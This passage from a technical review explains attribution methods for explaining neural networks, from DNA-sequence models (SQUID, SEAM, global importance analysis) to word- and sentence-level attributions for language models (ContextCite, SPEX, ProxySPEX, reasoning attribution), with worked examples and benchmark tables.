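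| Network | Saliency map | ISM | Linear surrogate | Full SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

Full SQUID ranked first for every network, and its advantage over ISM was statistically significant each time. Replacing ISM with a linear surrogate fitted over the wider region raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.02 for the two smaller networks but did not raise it for Enformer. Adding the curve and the noise model raised it by about another 0.03 for all three. The form of the surrogate therefore accounted for most of the improvement for the two smaller networks and all of it for Enformer.

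One possible reason is saturation. SQUID's scores measure effects on the hidden scale φ, before the curve levels off, whereas ISM scores include any levelling off in the network's output. If the network and the laboratory assay level off at different points, scores on φ could match the measurements better. Seitz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The region sampled in this test was also less local than the word "neighbourhood" suggests. The mutations covered each regulatory sequence and 400 letters on either side. At a 10% mutation rate, a typical copy therefore differs from the human sequence at about 100 to 140 positions, and SQUID estimates the effect of a single change from copies like these.

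These correlations measure how well each map matches laboratory results, not how faithfully it describes the network. An ISM score is exactly what the network predicts for a mutation, so a map that matches the laboratory results better than ISM does must differ from the network's predictions. Seitz and colleagues count this in SQUID's favour, and suggest that surrogates could improve on the predictions of the networks they imitate. That would suit a geneticist assessing a patient's mutation, but ISM is the better choice for an engineer who wants to know what Enformer predicts for that mutation. Even the best correlation in the table, 0.48, corresponds to only 23% of the variance in the measured effects.

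### SEAM: sorting the mutants

SQUID reports one average for the whole region, and an average can hide groups of sequences that behave differently. Site A's weight of 0.52 in the earlier example of two redundant sites was such an average. The 10% library behind it consists of four groups:

| Sites intact | Share of a 10% library | Effect of breaking A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 23% | 0 |
| Only A | 25% | −1 |
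| Only B | 25% | A is already broken |
| Neither | 27% | A is already broken |

An ISM map of a mutant from the second row would highlight site A. Maps from the first row would show nothing at either site. Sorting the maps into groups, as SEAM does, would reveal the redundancy.

Seitz and colleagues usually start from a library like SQUID's, with 100,000 variants at a 10% mutation rate, and compute a DeepSHAP map for every variant. They then cluster the maps by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. Averaging the maps within each cluster reduces noise and shows which motifs the network responds to in those variants.

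The next step is to find out which mutations put a variant in its cluster. If *p<sub>b</sub>* is the share of a cluster's members with letter *b* at a given position, the entropy of the position is

$$H=-\sum_{b}p_b\log_2 p_b$$

At each position in the full library, 90% of variants keep the original letter and 3.3% have each of the three alternatives, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. A position near 0 bits has the same letter in every member of a cluster, so the cluster's pattern depends on that letter. A position well above 0.63 bits has lost its original letter unusually often, which suggests the cluster consists of variants with a broken motif there. Positions close to 0.63 bits are irrelevant to the cluster. A separate count of mismatches with the original sequence identifies replacements that all members share.

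In one fruit-fly sequence, this count showed that every member of one cluster had the same single-letter replacement in an AP-1 site, where a protein activates genes. The cluster's average map showed a site for TTK, a repressor, in its place, and DeepSTARR predicted far lower activity. ISM on the original sequence would also have detected the drop, but it could not have shown whether the mutation only broke an activating site or also created a repressing one. In another cluster, every member had the same two replacements, which moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right with little change in predicted activity.

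The most striking result, which single-letter scores would not have shown, comes from the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3, the stretch of DNA where transcription of the gene into RNA begins. Seitz and colleagues studied it with CLIPNET, a network that predicts where transcription starts, how strongly, and in which direction. In a 1% library, they found a cluster whose members shared two replacements that together created a CAAT box, a common promoter motif. With both replacements, the predicted activity rose and the predicted direction of transcription reversed.

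Either replacement alone hardly changed the maps and changed the predicted activity only modestly. With both replacements, CLIPNET also began to respond to a start-site motif that was already in the original sequence but had no predicted function without a CAAT box nearby.

Pairwise ISM could find this pair too, but it would have to test about 4.5 million double mutants, because CLIPNET reads 1,000 letters. SEAM needs far fewer sequences because it samples the pairs at random. Random sampling will also miss some pairs, since a 1% library contains any particular pair only about once.

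These results describe the networks, and they don't show whether the mutated promoter would behave this way in a cell. Justin Kinney, who worked on both methods, told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that virtual experiments are "no replacement for actual laboratory experiments".

SEAM can also run on laboratory data without a network. Seitz and colleagues applied it to measurements of how strongly the protein ZFP187 binds every possible eight-letter sequence, building each map from measured differences between neighbouring sequences. The clusters matched the protein's known main and alternative binding patterns, which suggests that the clustering step can recover real structure.

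### Does the choice of region matter less for SEAM?

Seitz and colleagues report that SEAM's findings held up when they changed the mutation rate, library size, number of clusters, clustering algorithm and attribution method. Mutation rate and library size also had little effect on SQUID's maps of AP-1 sites. These results are the best evidence that an attribution result does not depend mainly on where one samples.

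Part of the explanation is that SEAM's output is coarser than a score. The size of a score can change a lot with the mutation rate, as it did for the redundant sites, while the list of motifs that appear in some cluster stays the same. A library of 100,000 variants also contains a given single-letter replacement about 3,300 times at 10% mutation and 330 times at 1%, which is enough that a switch like the one from AP-1 to TTK should show up at both rates.

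Patterns that need several specific changes are more sensitive to the mutation rate, because a given pair of changes is about 100 times rarer at 1% than at 10%. But a higher rate also breaks more of the surrounding motifs, and a new site may need those to have any effect.

### A signal that mutations do not remove

Seitz and colleagues found that motif signals in the maps of a SEAM library appeared and disappeared as the letters changed, while a diffuse pattern of scores stayed almost constant across clusters. They call the motif signals the foreground and the diffuse pattern the background.

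To separate the motifs from the background, they take each cluster's average map and set the scores to zero wherever the entropy is below half its normal value, since those positions belong to the cluster's motifs. They average the remaining scores over all clusters to get the background, then rescale it to fit each cluster and subtract it. At the promoter of the human gene PPIF, the subtraction left sharper motifs that closely matched entries in a motif database. The background there followed the proportion of G and C in the sequence, whereas in fruit-fly sequences it often favoured A and T.

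Different attribution methods gave nearly identical backgrounds, as did networks trained on two different laboratory measurements of DNA accessibility, which suggests that the background is not just noise. Seitz and colleagues conclude that it probably reflects real properties of the DNA, such as its shape or flexibility, though they do not know which. The agreement makes it unlikely that the background is a quirk of one assay. It could still come from the network design, because all the networks in this comparison were versions of one model, ChromBPNet.

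Whether a signal is "insensitive to mutation" also depends on the library. Random mutation at a 10% rate barely alters a sequence's overall composition. If G and C make up 60% of the letters before mutation, they make up about 59% afterwards, so a network that responds to composition will give nearly the same background signal for every variant. In fully random DNA, the share would fall to 50% and the signal could change considerably. The line between foreground and background therefore depends on the sampled region, even if it is stable over the mutation rates that Seitz and colleagues tried.

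### Putting motifs into random sequences

SQUID and SEAM mostly explore the surroundings of one natural sequence. Global importance analysis starts from the motif instead and asks what it does on average in many unrelated sequences. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, define the effect of a motif as

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[F(x_n\text{ with the motif inserted})-F(x_n)\Big]$$

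where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>* are background sequences. The earlier scores for site A of the redundant pair, almost 1 in random DNA and 0 in the original sequence, show how far insertion and removal can differ. Nagai and colleagues describe insertion as a test of whether a feature is sufficient and removal as a test of whether it is necessary.

Koo and colleagues used the method on ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind short pieces of RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted one, two and three copies of its motif, UGCAUG, into 1,000 artificial sequences. Each copy added about the same amount to the prediction, unless two copies stood too close together. The same was true of a weaker version of the motif. ISM maps had given some indication that several weak sites could make up for one strong site, but only the insertions measured the size of the effect.

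An average over random backgrounds can also hide how a motif's effect depends on its context. The protein VTS1 prefers its motif in the loop of a hairpin, where an RNA strand folds back on itself. When Koo and colleagues designed sequences that form hairpins, the motif raised ResidualBind's prediction more in the loop than in the paired stem, a preference the network had learned from sequences alone. An average over unstructured RNA would have combined the two effects into one number.

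The insertion test also revealed a likely flaw in the data. A stretch of Gs and Cs near one end of the RNA raised the predictions in nearly all of the 244 binding experiments, whatever the protein. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but note that many steps of the laboratory protocol could have caused it. If the protocol was the cause, the test correctly identified what the network had learned, which was a feature of the experiment rather than of the proteins.

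The user has to choose the background sequences, just as SQUID's user chooses a mutation rate. Koo and colleagues tried seven kinds, including shuffled sequences and real ones with low or high binding, and got consistent results. They note that the results may be consistent because the experiment itself used highly varied, almost random RNA, and they recommend testing several backgrounds on other data. The choice is a bigger problem for networks trained on genomes, because random DNA is quite unlike their training data, and Nagai and colleagues' earlier warning about poor predictions on unfamiliar sequences applies.

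SQUID can combine the two approaches by fitting its surrogate to partly mutated sites in random DNA. Seitz and colleagues did this for BPNet and recovered the known motifs of four mouse proteins. They also found the regular preference for A and T around Nanog sites again, so it can't be an accident of the genomic sequences where they first saw it.

A surrogate can describe a network's behaviour without scoring individual letters. Liu, Cordero and Kinney (2026), in *PoolParty*, studied SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and rejoin RNA. They inserted 2,000 decoy cutting sites of varying strength at each of 100 positions around a real cutting site in the human gene SMN2. They then modelled how much each decoy reduced the network's use of the real site, using only the decoy's strength and position. For held-out combinations, the model had an R² of 0.82 for decoys on the exon side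 of the real site and 0.71 for those on the intron side. Including curved effects and an interaction between strength and position improved the fit substantially. The resulting rule is short and testable, but it describes averages over 20 decoys at a time, in the surroundings of one gene.

### Swapping motifs between contexts

Swap experiments measure how much the surrounding sequence contributes by itself. Global importance analysis cannot measure this, because each background appears both with and without the motif, so its own contribution cancels in the subtraction. Suppose a network predicts an activity of 8 for one sequence and 2 for another. A researcher puts the motifs of the second sequence into the surroundings of the first, at the same positions and spacing. The prediction should drop to 2 if the motifs determine the activity, and stay at 8 if the surroundings do.

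*Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* (2025) describes many such swaps, which used attribution maps to locate the motifs. The surrounding sequence influenced predicted activity more than the motifs did, and sometimes accounted for most of it. Its influence was strongest for housekeeping genes, which are active in nearly all cells, where the motifs only modestly adjusted a level set by the surroundings. Motifs mattered more for genes that control development.

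This fits SEAM's finding of a persistent background signal, and it suggests that reading an attribution map only as a list of motifs can miss relevant signal. But "context" in this experiment means everything that the attribution maps did not mark as a motif. If a map misses a weak or redundant site, the experiment leaves that site in place when it moves the motifs and counts its effect as context.

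### Pooling maps from many sequences

Researchers most often turn local maps into a general account by collecting them from thousands of natural sequences and looking for recurring patterns. TF-MoDISco, a widely used program, cuts out the short stretches with high scores, known as seqlets, and groups similar ones into motifs. Schreiber (2026) explains in *Tangermeme* that TF-MoDISco's first step deliberately takes too many stretches and makes them too long, because later steps can split or discard them. Schreiber's own toolkit picks out shorter stretches and matches them to a database of known motifs.

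Pooling attribution maps from many regions can show whether a difference seen at one region holds more generally. Schreiber compared two networks, BPNet and Beluga, that both predict where the human protein MYC binds. At one promoter, different motifs accounted for their predictions. This could have been an accident, so Schreiber counted the motifs in the maps of all the regions in the dataset where MYC binds. BPNet relied almost exclusively on the MYC motif, while Beluga also relied on many others, including motifs associated with accessible DNA. The counts support the general conclusion that the two networks predict the same measurement in different ways.

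TF-MoDISco cuts attribution maps into pieces, which loses the arrangement of motifs within each sequence. Schreiber's toolkit recovers some of it by counting which motifs occur together and how far apart they are. SEAM, by Seitz and colleagues, keeps the arrangement by clustering whole maps, which works only because all the mutants come from one sequence and line up letter for letter. Unrelated stretches of the genome don't line up, so SEAM cannot pool them to find recurring motifs as TF-MoDISco does. SEAM can, however, identify which mutations would turn one motif into another, which TF-MoDISco cannot.

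Pooling local maps does not reveal motifs that all of them miss. For example, ISM misses motifs that usually occur in redundant pairs, and collecting more ISM maps from similar sequences will not help. How often a motif appears in the maps also doesn't measure the strength of its effect, because a common motif can have a weak effect and a rare one can have a strong effect.

Some researchers pool attribution maps to propose motifs, then insert the motifs into sequences to test them. *TSPTFBS 2.0* (2023), a study of binding sites in plants, found motifs with TF-MoDISco and inserted the best match to each one at five positions in 1,000 of its negative examples. It averaged the change in predicted binding to measure each motif's effect. This test catches motifs that score highly for incidental reasons, but it cannot recover a motif that didn't score highly in any map.

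### Long inputs and larger networks

All these methods need many runs of the network. For DeepSTARR's 249 letters, ISM takes 748 runs and a standard SQUID library takes 100,000. SEAM needs more computation because it computes a map for each variant. With 100 shuffled baselines per map, as Seitz and colleagues used for DeepSHAP, a library of 100,000 variants requires 10 million comparisons between a variant and a baseline. Seitz and colleagues recommend SQUID for close study of particular sequences rather than for surveys of the whole genome.

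A network like AlphaGenome reads about a million letters, so an additive surrogate for the entire input would have about three million independent letter effects, 30 times the number of sequences in a standard library. The user must therefore choose a short window to mutate and leave the other letters unchanged. This additional choice of region can affect the scores, because a site inside the window will get a low score if a redundant site outside it stays intact in every mutant.

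SEAM samples many mutants, but it is still limited by the attribution maps it uses. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the additivity of its attribution method, since every map still has one score per letter. Comparing maps between clusters partly overcomes this, as it did at the PIK3R3 promoter, but only for combinations of mutations in the library.

Independent tests of these methods would be valuable, because Peter Koo co-wrote the papers that introduced SQUID, SEAM and global importance analysis. Other groups have started to adopt the tools, although adoption does not repeat the benchmarks. For example, OmniGenBench, a software toolkit for genomic models, includes SQUID with a default library of 10,000 sequences, a tenth of the original size.

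The largest collection of local results for AlphaGenome is the AlphaGenome Atlas, which Switzerland Omics (2026) describes as a table from Google DeepMind that scores every possible one-letter change in the human genome. A geneticist can look up a mutation there without running the network. Comparing scores from different places in the genome is harder. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) tests whether a given raw score means the same thing in different places by checking scores for 15 regulatory elements against laboratory measurements. AlphaGenome's developers supply no threshold for a large effect, so users apply their own. SQUID's benchmark could not have detected differences in scale between regulatory sequences, because it computed a separate correlation for each one, and a correlation ignores scale.

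The Atlas also covers only one neighbourhood, the sequences that differ from the reference genome by a single letter. It doesn't include combinations of two changes, so it could not show an effect like the one CLIPNET predicts at the PIK3R3 promoter.

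## How far can word-level attributions explain a language model?

Most one-word changes to a sentence give something nobody would write, unlike one-letter changes to a DNA sequence, which always give another possible DNA sequence. An attribution method for text must therefore either run the model on unnatural inputs or use a second model to generate natural ones, and this choice affects the scores.

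### What counts as nearby text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 30,000, replacing one token in a 20-token sentence can produce about 600,000 different sentences, compared with 600 sequences from changing one letter in a 200-letter DNA sequence. Instead of trying every replacement, researchers usually remove each token in turn and record how the output changes, which takes 20 runs.

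Gradients also need more interpretation for text than for DNA. Because each token enters the model as an embedding, the gradient *G* at one position is a vector of several hundred numbers or more. The first-order estimate of how the output changes when token *b* replaces token *a* is *G* · (*e<sub>b</sub>* − *e<sub>a</sub>*), where *e<sub>a</sub>* and *e<sub>b</sub>* are their embeddings. Most maps instead show one number per token, which may be the length of *G*, the mean of its entries, or its dot product with *e<sub>a</sub>* (gradient times input).

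Methods that alter the text have four main options:

- **Deletion** removes a word and often breaks the grammar.
- **Masking** puts a placeholder token where the word was.
- **Resampling** has a language model fill the gap with a word that fits.
- **Paraphrasing** rewrites a passage but keeps its meaning, which tests whether the output depends on the wording.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unnatural such changes are for Gemma-2b, a small Google language model. They altered the highest-scoring words in sentences from film reviews, then counted how many of the altered sentences were less probable under the model than 99% of the originals. The table shows the results for words chosen by gradient length.

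| Change to the chosen words | Unusual texts, model fine-tuned on the reviews | Unusual texts, general instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–1.1% | 1.4–8.3% |

Masking therefore produced inputs that were far from ordinary text for the general model, but not for the fine-tuned one. The results also depended on which words were removed. When KernelSHAP chose the words, deleting them produced texts that were unusual for the general model 81.4% of the time.

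The rewritten sentences are fluent but not typical neighbours, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the second model to write text with a specified label, and they specified a different label from the one Gemma had predicted.

### A worked example: a negated review

For example, suppose a classifier is given the review "The film was not bad". Its output is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

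| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| The film was not bad | 1 |
| The film was bad | −3 |
| The film was not | −1 |
| The film was | 0 |
| The film was so bad | −4 |
| The film was not good | −3 |

Deleting "not" lowers the output from 1 to −3, so "not" scores 4. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1, so "bad" scores 2.

Now suppose we resample one word at a time. The second model fills the gap before "bad" with "so" half the time and "not" half the time. The average output is −1.5, and "not" scores 2.5. The model fills the gap after "not" with "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. The average output is −2.2, and "bad" scores 3.2, so it now ranks above "not" instead of below it.

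Resampling scores also depend on how predictable a word is. If the second model always restored the original word, that word would score 0 even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

Surrogate methods sample a wider region. For example, we can delete "not", "bad", both or neither with equal probability and fit an additive model to the four outputs.

| Sampled region | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
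|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 4 | 2 |
| One word resampled | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Each word deleted with 50% probability | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The score of "bad" is now negative because half of these texts lack "not", and in those texts "bad" lowers the output by 3. The additive model explains only 29% of the variance in the four outputs. The rest comes from the interaction between the two words, 1 − (−3) − (−1) + 0 = 5, which is larger than any single-word score in the table.

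### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about word scores in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They deleted low-scoring words from an input one at a time, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They computed the scores with gradient times input, which picked the same words for removal as scoring each word by deleting it.

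Removing low-scoring words often left only one or two words that meant nothing to people. If the removed words had been unimportant, the important ones should have remained. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

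| Task | Average words left | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (cases where it does) | 1.5 | 76 | 28 |

The human scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the paragraph questions, where they are F1 scores.

The scores at each step could be correct and still give this result, because each one applies only to the text that remains. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. The last remaining word is sufficient only in a weak sense, because the prediction stays the same when the other words are removed but not when they are replaced.

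Feng and colleagues think the main problem is that the models were too confident about fragments unlike anything in their training data. They trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, while the reduced questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether an attribution map finds the right words if they already know which words the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by adding artificial tokens to two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. They used three rules:

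- a single token determines the label;
- a token determines the label only if a second special token is present;
- the order of two tokens determines the label.

Adding examples that followed a shortcut rule made each training set 20% larger. Models trained on this data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new examples containing the shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so the shortcut tokens must have driven the first group's predictions.

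The table gives the average share of shortcut tokens among each method's one or two top-ranked tokens, across the nine combinations of dataset and rule. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and an LSTM is an older type that processes words one after another.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.35 | 0.42 |
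| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, "unknown word" token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The plain gradient was by far the best method for BERT, but only when the score was the gradient's length. Using the mean of its entries instead more than halved the result, because positive and negative entries cancel. No method was best for both networks, and a method that worked on single tokens did not necessarily work on pairs.

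The choice of placeholder also affected LIME. On the shorter reviews with the two-token rule, LIME found 88% of the shortcut tokens in BERT with the unknown-word token as the placeholder, but only 62% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token while learning the task, but not the mask token.

The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can show that a word is influential but not which label the word supports. The planted tokens were also unusually clear evidence, and real shortcuts may be harder to find. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted a more realistic shortcut by linking actors' names to the verdicts of film reviews. In a large language model, a method based on attention heads separated these names from other words better than the standard attribution methods.

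Gradient length also did well when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured what share of the words, highest-scoring first, the second model had to rewrite to change the fine-tuned Gemma's prediction. A lower share is better, and they stopped at 50%. On long film reviews, the average was 29% for words ranked by gradient length and 44% for words chosen at random. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did no better than random, although they ran integrated gradients with only five steps and a baseline of zeros. On news articles with four possible topics, all the methods were close to random.

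### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

People often give a language model documents to read and want to know which parts led to a statement in its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) answer this with a surrogate model in *ContextCite*. Their method repeatedly deletes random sentences from the documents and calculates how probable the original statement is without them, so the model doesn't have to generate a new answer each time.

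Let *v<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if sentence *j* remains and 0 if it has been deleted, and let *p*(*v*) be the probability of the statement. ContextCite fits

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_jv_j$$

by least squares with a penalty on the sum of the |*w<sub>j</sub>*|, which sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. The left-hand side undoes a sigmoid, so ContextCite allows for the kind of global epistasis that SQUID handles with a fitted curve, but it fixes the curve's shape in advance.

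ContextCite samples every subset of sentences with equal probability. For a context of 98 sentences, a typical sample keeps 49, give or take 5, and no sample is likely to resemble the full context. A sentence's weight is its average effect when about half of the others are missing. This can be useful for citations, because two sentences that contain the same fact can both receive a positive weight, as the two redundant sites did in a mutation library. *AttriBoT*, a paper on estimating the effect of deleting one source at a time with less computation, describes ContextCite as approximating those effects (*AttriBoT*, 2024), but ContextCite's weights match them only if the sentences' effects are additive.

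Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat gradient length, attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. Deleting each sentence separately would take 166 runs for an average article in one of the datasets. ContextCite improved further with up to 256 runs.

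A small number of runs is enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, two were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both nearly equaled the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

ContextCite finds the sentences in the context that led a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If the statement came from misreading a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. To check answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether its answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing it the whole context.

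### SPEX and ProxySPEX: adding interactions

A linear surrogate can't represent the interaction between the words in "not bad". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, while SPEX looks for the combinations of words that matter most.

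It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words. With *u* = 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is absent, and *v* defined in the same way for "bad", the earlier example becomes

$$-0.75+0.75u-0.25v+1.25uv$$

The pair has the largest coefficient. A text of *n* words has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible terms, so SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It finds the large ones in three steps:

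1. It runs the model on 256 masked versions of the text, chosen so that a Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins. Each bin gives the sum of its coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large one.
2. It repeats this with shifted masks. Each shift changes the signs of some coefficients, depending on which words they involve. The pattern of signs identifies the combination, by the same mathematics that corrects errors in digital communications.
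3. It subtracts the terms it has found from the bins and searches again for others. Three independent ways of sorting the coefficients help to separate terms that share a bin.

For a text of 93 to 215 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using ordinary random masks and fitting gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the outputs. It then converts the trees into the same kind of terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the paper's tests.

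| Method | How it samples removals | Runs for 128 words or sentences | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Every subset equally likely | 32–256 | Sparse linear model |
| SPEX | Designed masks that hide about half the text | 31,488 | Sparse sum of interactions |
| ProxySPEX | Every subset equally likely | 1,792–7,168 | Boosted trees, converted to interactions |

Kang and colleagues measured fit by predicting the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. The table gives the average *R*², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. The linear column shows results for a regression on uniformly random masks, similar in design to ContextCite.

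| Task | Length | SPEX | Linear fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Reasoning about a paragraph | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Interactions clearly improve the fit, but even SPEX leaves 18–37% of the variance unexplained in the longer texts. For article questions with 32 to 63 sentences, a simpler model that includes every pairwise interaction did slightly better than SPEX (0.59 against 0.57), but it becomes too slow for longer inputs.

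SHAP's values may still be correct despite its negative figures. As Kang and colleagues note, SHAP values are designed to add up to the output for the full text, while the test uses texts with about half the words missing. The test also favours methods fitted to the same kind of masks. In a 200-word text, nearly all the test masks hide between 80 and 120 words, so *R*² doesn't measure how well a surrogate predicts the effect of removing one or two words.

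A separate test removes only the words that each surrogate ranks as most influential, so the text stays closer to the original. In this test, SPEX beat the single-word methods on long texts. Butler and colleagues report that removing the words ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those a linear model selected. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX's fit with about a tenth of the runs.

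ProxySPEX works well when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, so do pairs of them. Butler and colleagues tested for this hierarchy on 20 examples from each of two tasks and found that over 80% of the relevant smaller combinations were also among the strongest. But they tested DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images with captions, so the result is limited evidence about large language models. In simulations with strong interactions but no such hierarchy, ProxySPEX's trees fitted poorly.

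An interaction can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues asked models about a trolley that was heading away from five people, so nobody needed to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two uses of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which fits the idea that it was responding to the famous version of the puzzle.

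For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which said that pulling the lever might strain the reader. That sentence should have made the right answer easier to find, but Kang and colleagues confirmed that it lowered accuracy. When they deleted it, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### Gradients and deletion on recent models

Gradients have produced several good results in recent tests on larger models. The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues did well in the deletion tests described earlier. Two of these scores ignore which word is correct and measure only how strongly each input token can shift the model's overall predictions. On models with one to four billion parameters, these two matched or beat scores computed for the correct word in most settings.

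*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives so that its scores account for curvature. HETA ranked first on all five measures in a test that deleted or inserted tokens in order of their scores. It still gives one score per token, so a reader cannot see which tokens interact.

Rankings like these depend on how the test alters the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares gradients, occlusion and plausible replacements on six language models, warns that results from masking cannot be compared with results from replacement. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), some tests are also biased because they let methods with higher average scores keep more of the input.

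Word-level scores take a lot of computation when the input is long. At the largest setting that Butler and colleagues tested, ProxySPEX would need about 80,000 model runs for 1,000 words. Scoring whole sentences or paragraphs takes fewer runs, but it hides interactions between the words inside them, such as "not" and "bad". Estimating the scores with a smaller model also saves time, but *AttriBoT* found that scores from smaller models were less faithful to the original model.

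### Attribution through generated reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each new token depends on both the prompt and the reasoning so far. Suppose the prompt is "A ticket costs £4. How much do three tickets cost?" and the model writes "Each ticket costs £4, and 3 × 4 = 12" before answering "£12". If we delete the price from the prompt but keep the reasoning, "£12" remains almost certain because the reasoning also contains the price, as with the two redundant sites. The price in the prompt therefore gets a score near zero, even though without it the model could have written that reasoning only by luck.

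*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by using a graph to trace influence from the prompt through the generated text to the answer. In the ticket example, the price influences the reasoning, and the reasoning influences the answer. On eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, combining the graph with five attribution methods improved results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11% and a maximum of 30%.

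Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate how each reasoning step affects the probability of later steps, using a number of runs that grows only linearly with the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, their scores were more faithful than those of alternative methods. They also showed that the structure of the reasoning differs between models and subjects.

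Another option is to score the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It records one chain of reasoning per question, then measures how probable that same text is when parts of the input change. In the ticket example, the price would now score highly, because the words "Each ticket costs £4" become unlikely without it.

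Keeping the text fixed makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't show what the model would have written after a deletion. A deletion can make the original reasoning improbable while the model still reaches the same answer through different reasoning. To find out how often that happens, we have to delete the passage and let the model generate its reasoning and answer again, many times if its output is random.

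## Do explanations of a model's internal parts hold beyond the prompts studied?

Researchers score the internal parts of a language model much as they score the words of its prompt, by changing one part and measuring how the output changes. These scores also depend on which prompts are sampled. A part that determines the answer to one prompt may contribute nothing to the answer to another, and a researcher who has studied only the first prompt can't tell whether the part matters for the second.

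A transformer passes every token of the prompt through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a head's attention pattern determines how much information it takes from each token. Layers of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each token separately. The activation of a head or neuron is its numerical output for a given prompt.

### Attribution patching

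Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation with the one it has on another prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for the country with the same prompt for Beijing. To measure how much one attention head helps the model answer "Spain", a researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the Barcelona prompt with that head's activation copied from the Beijing run.

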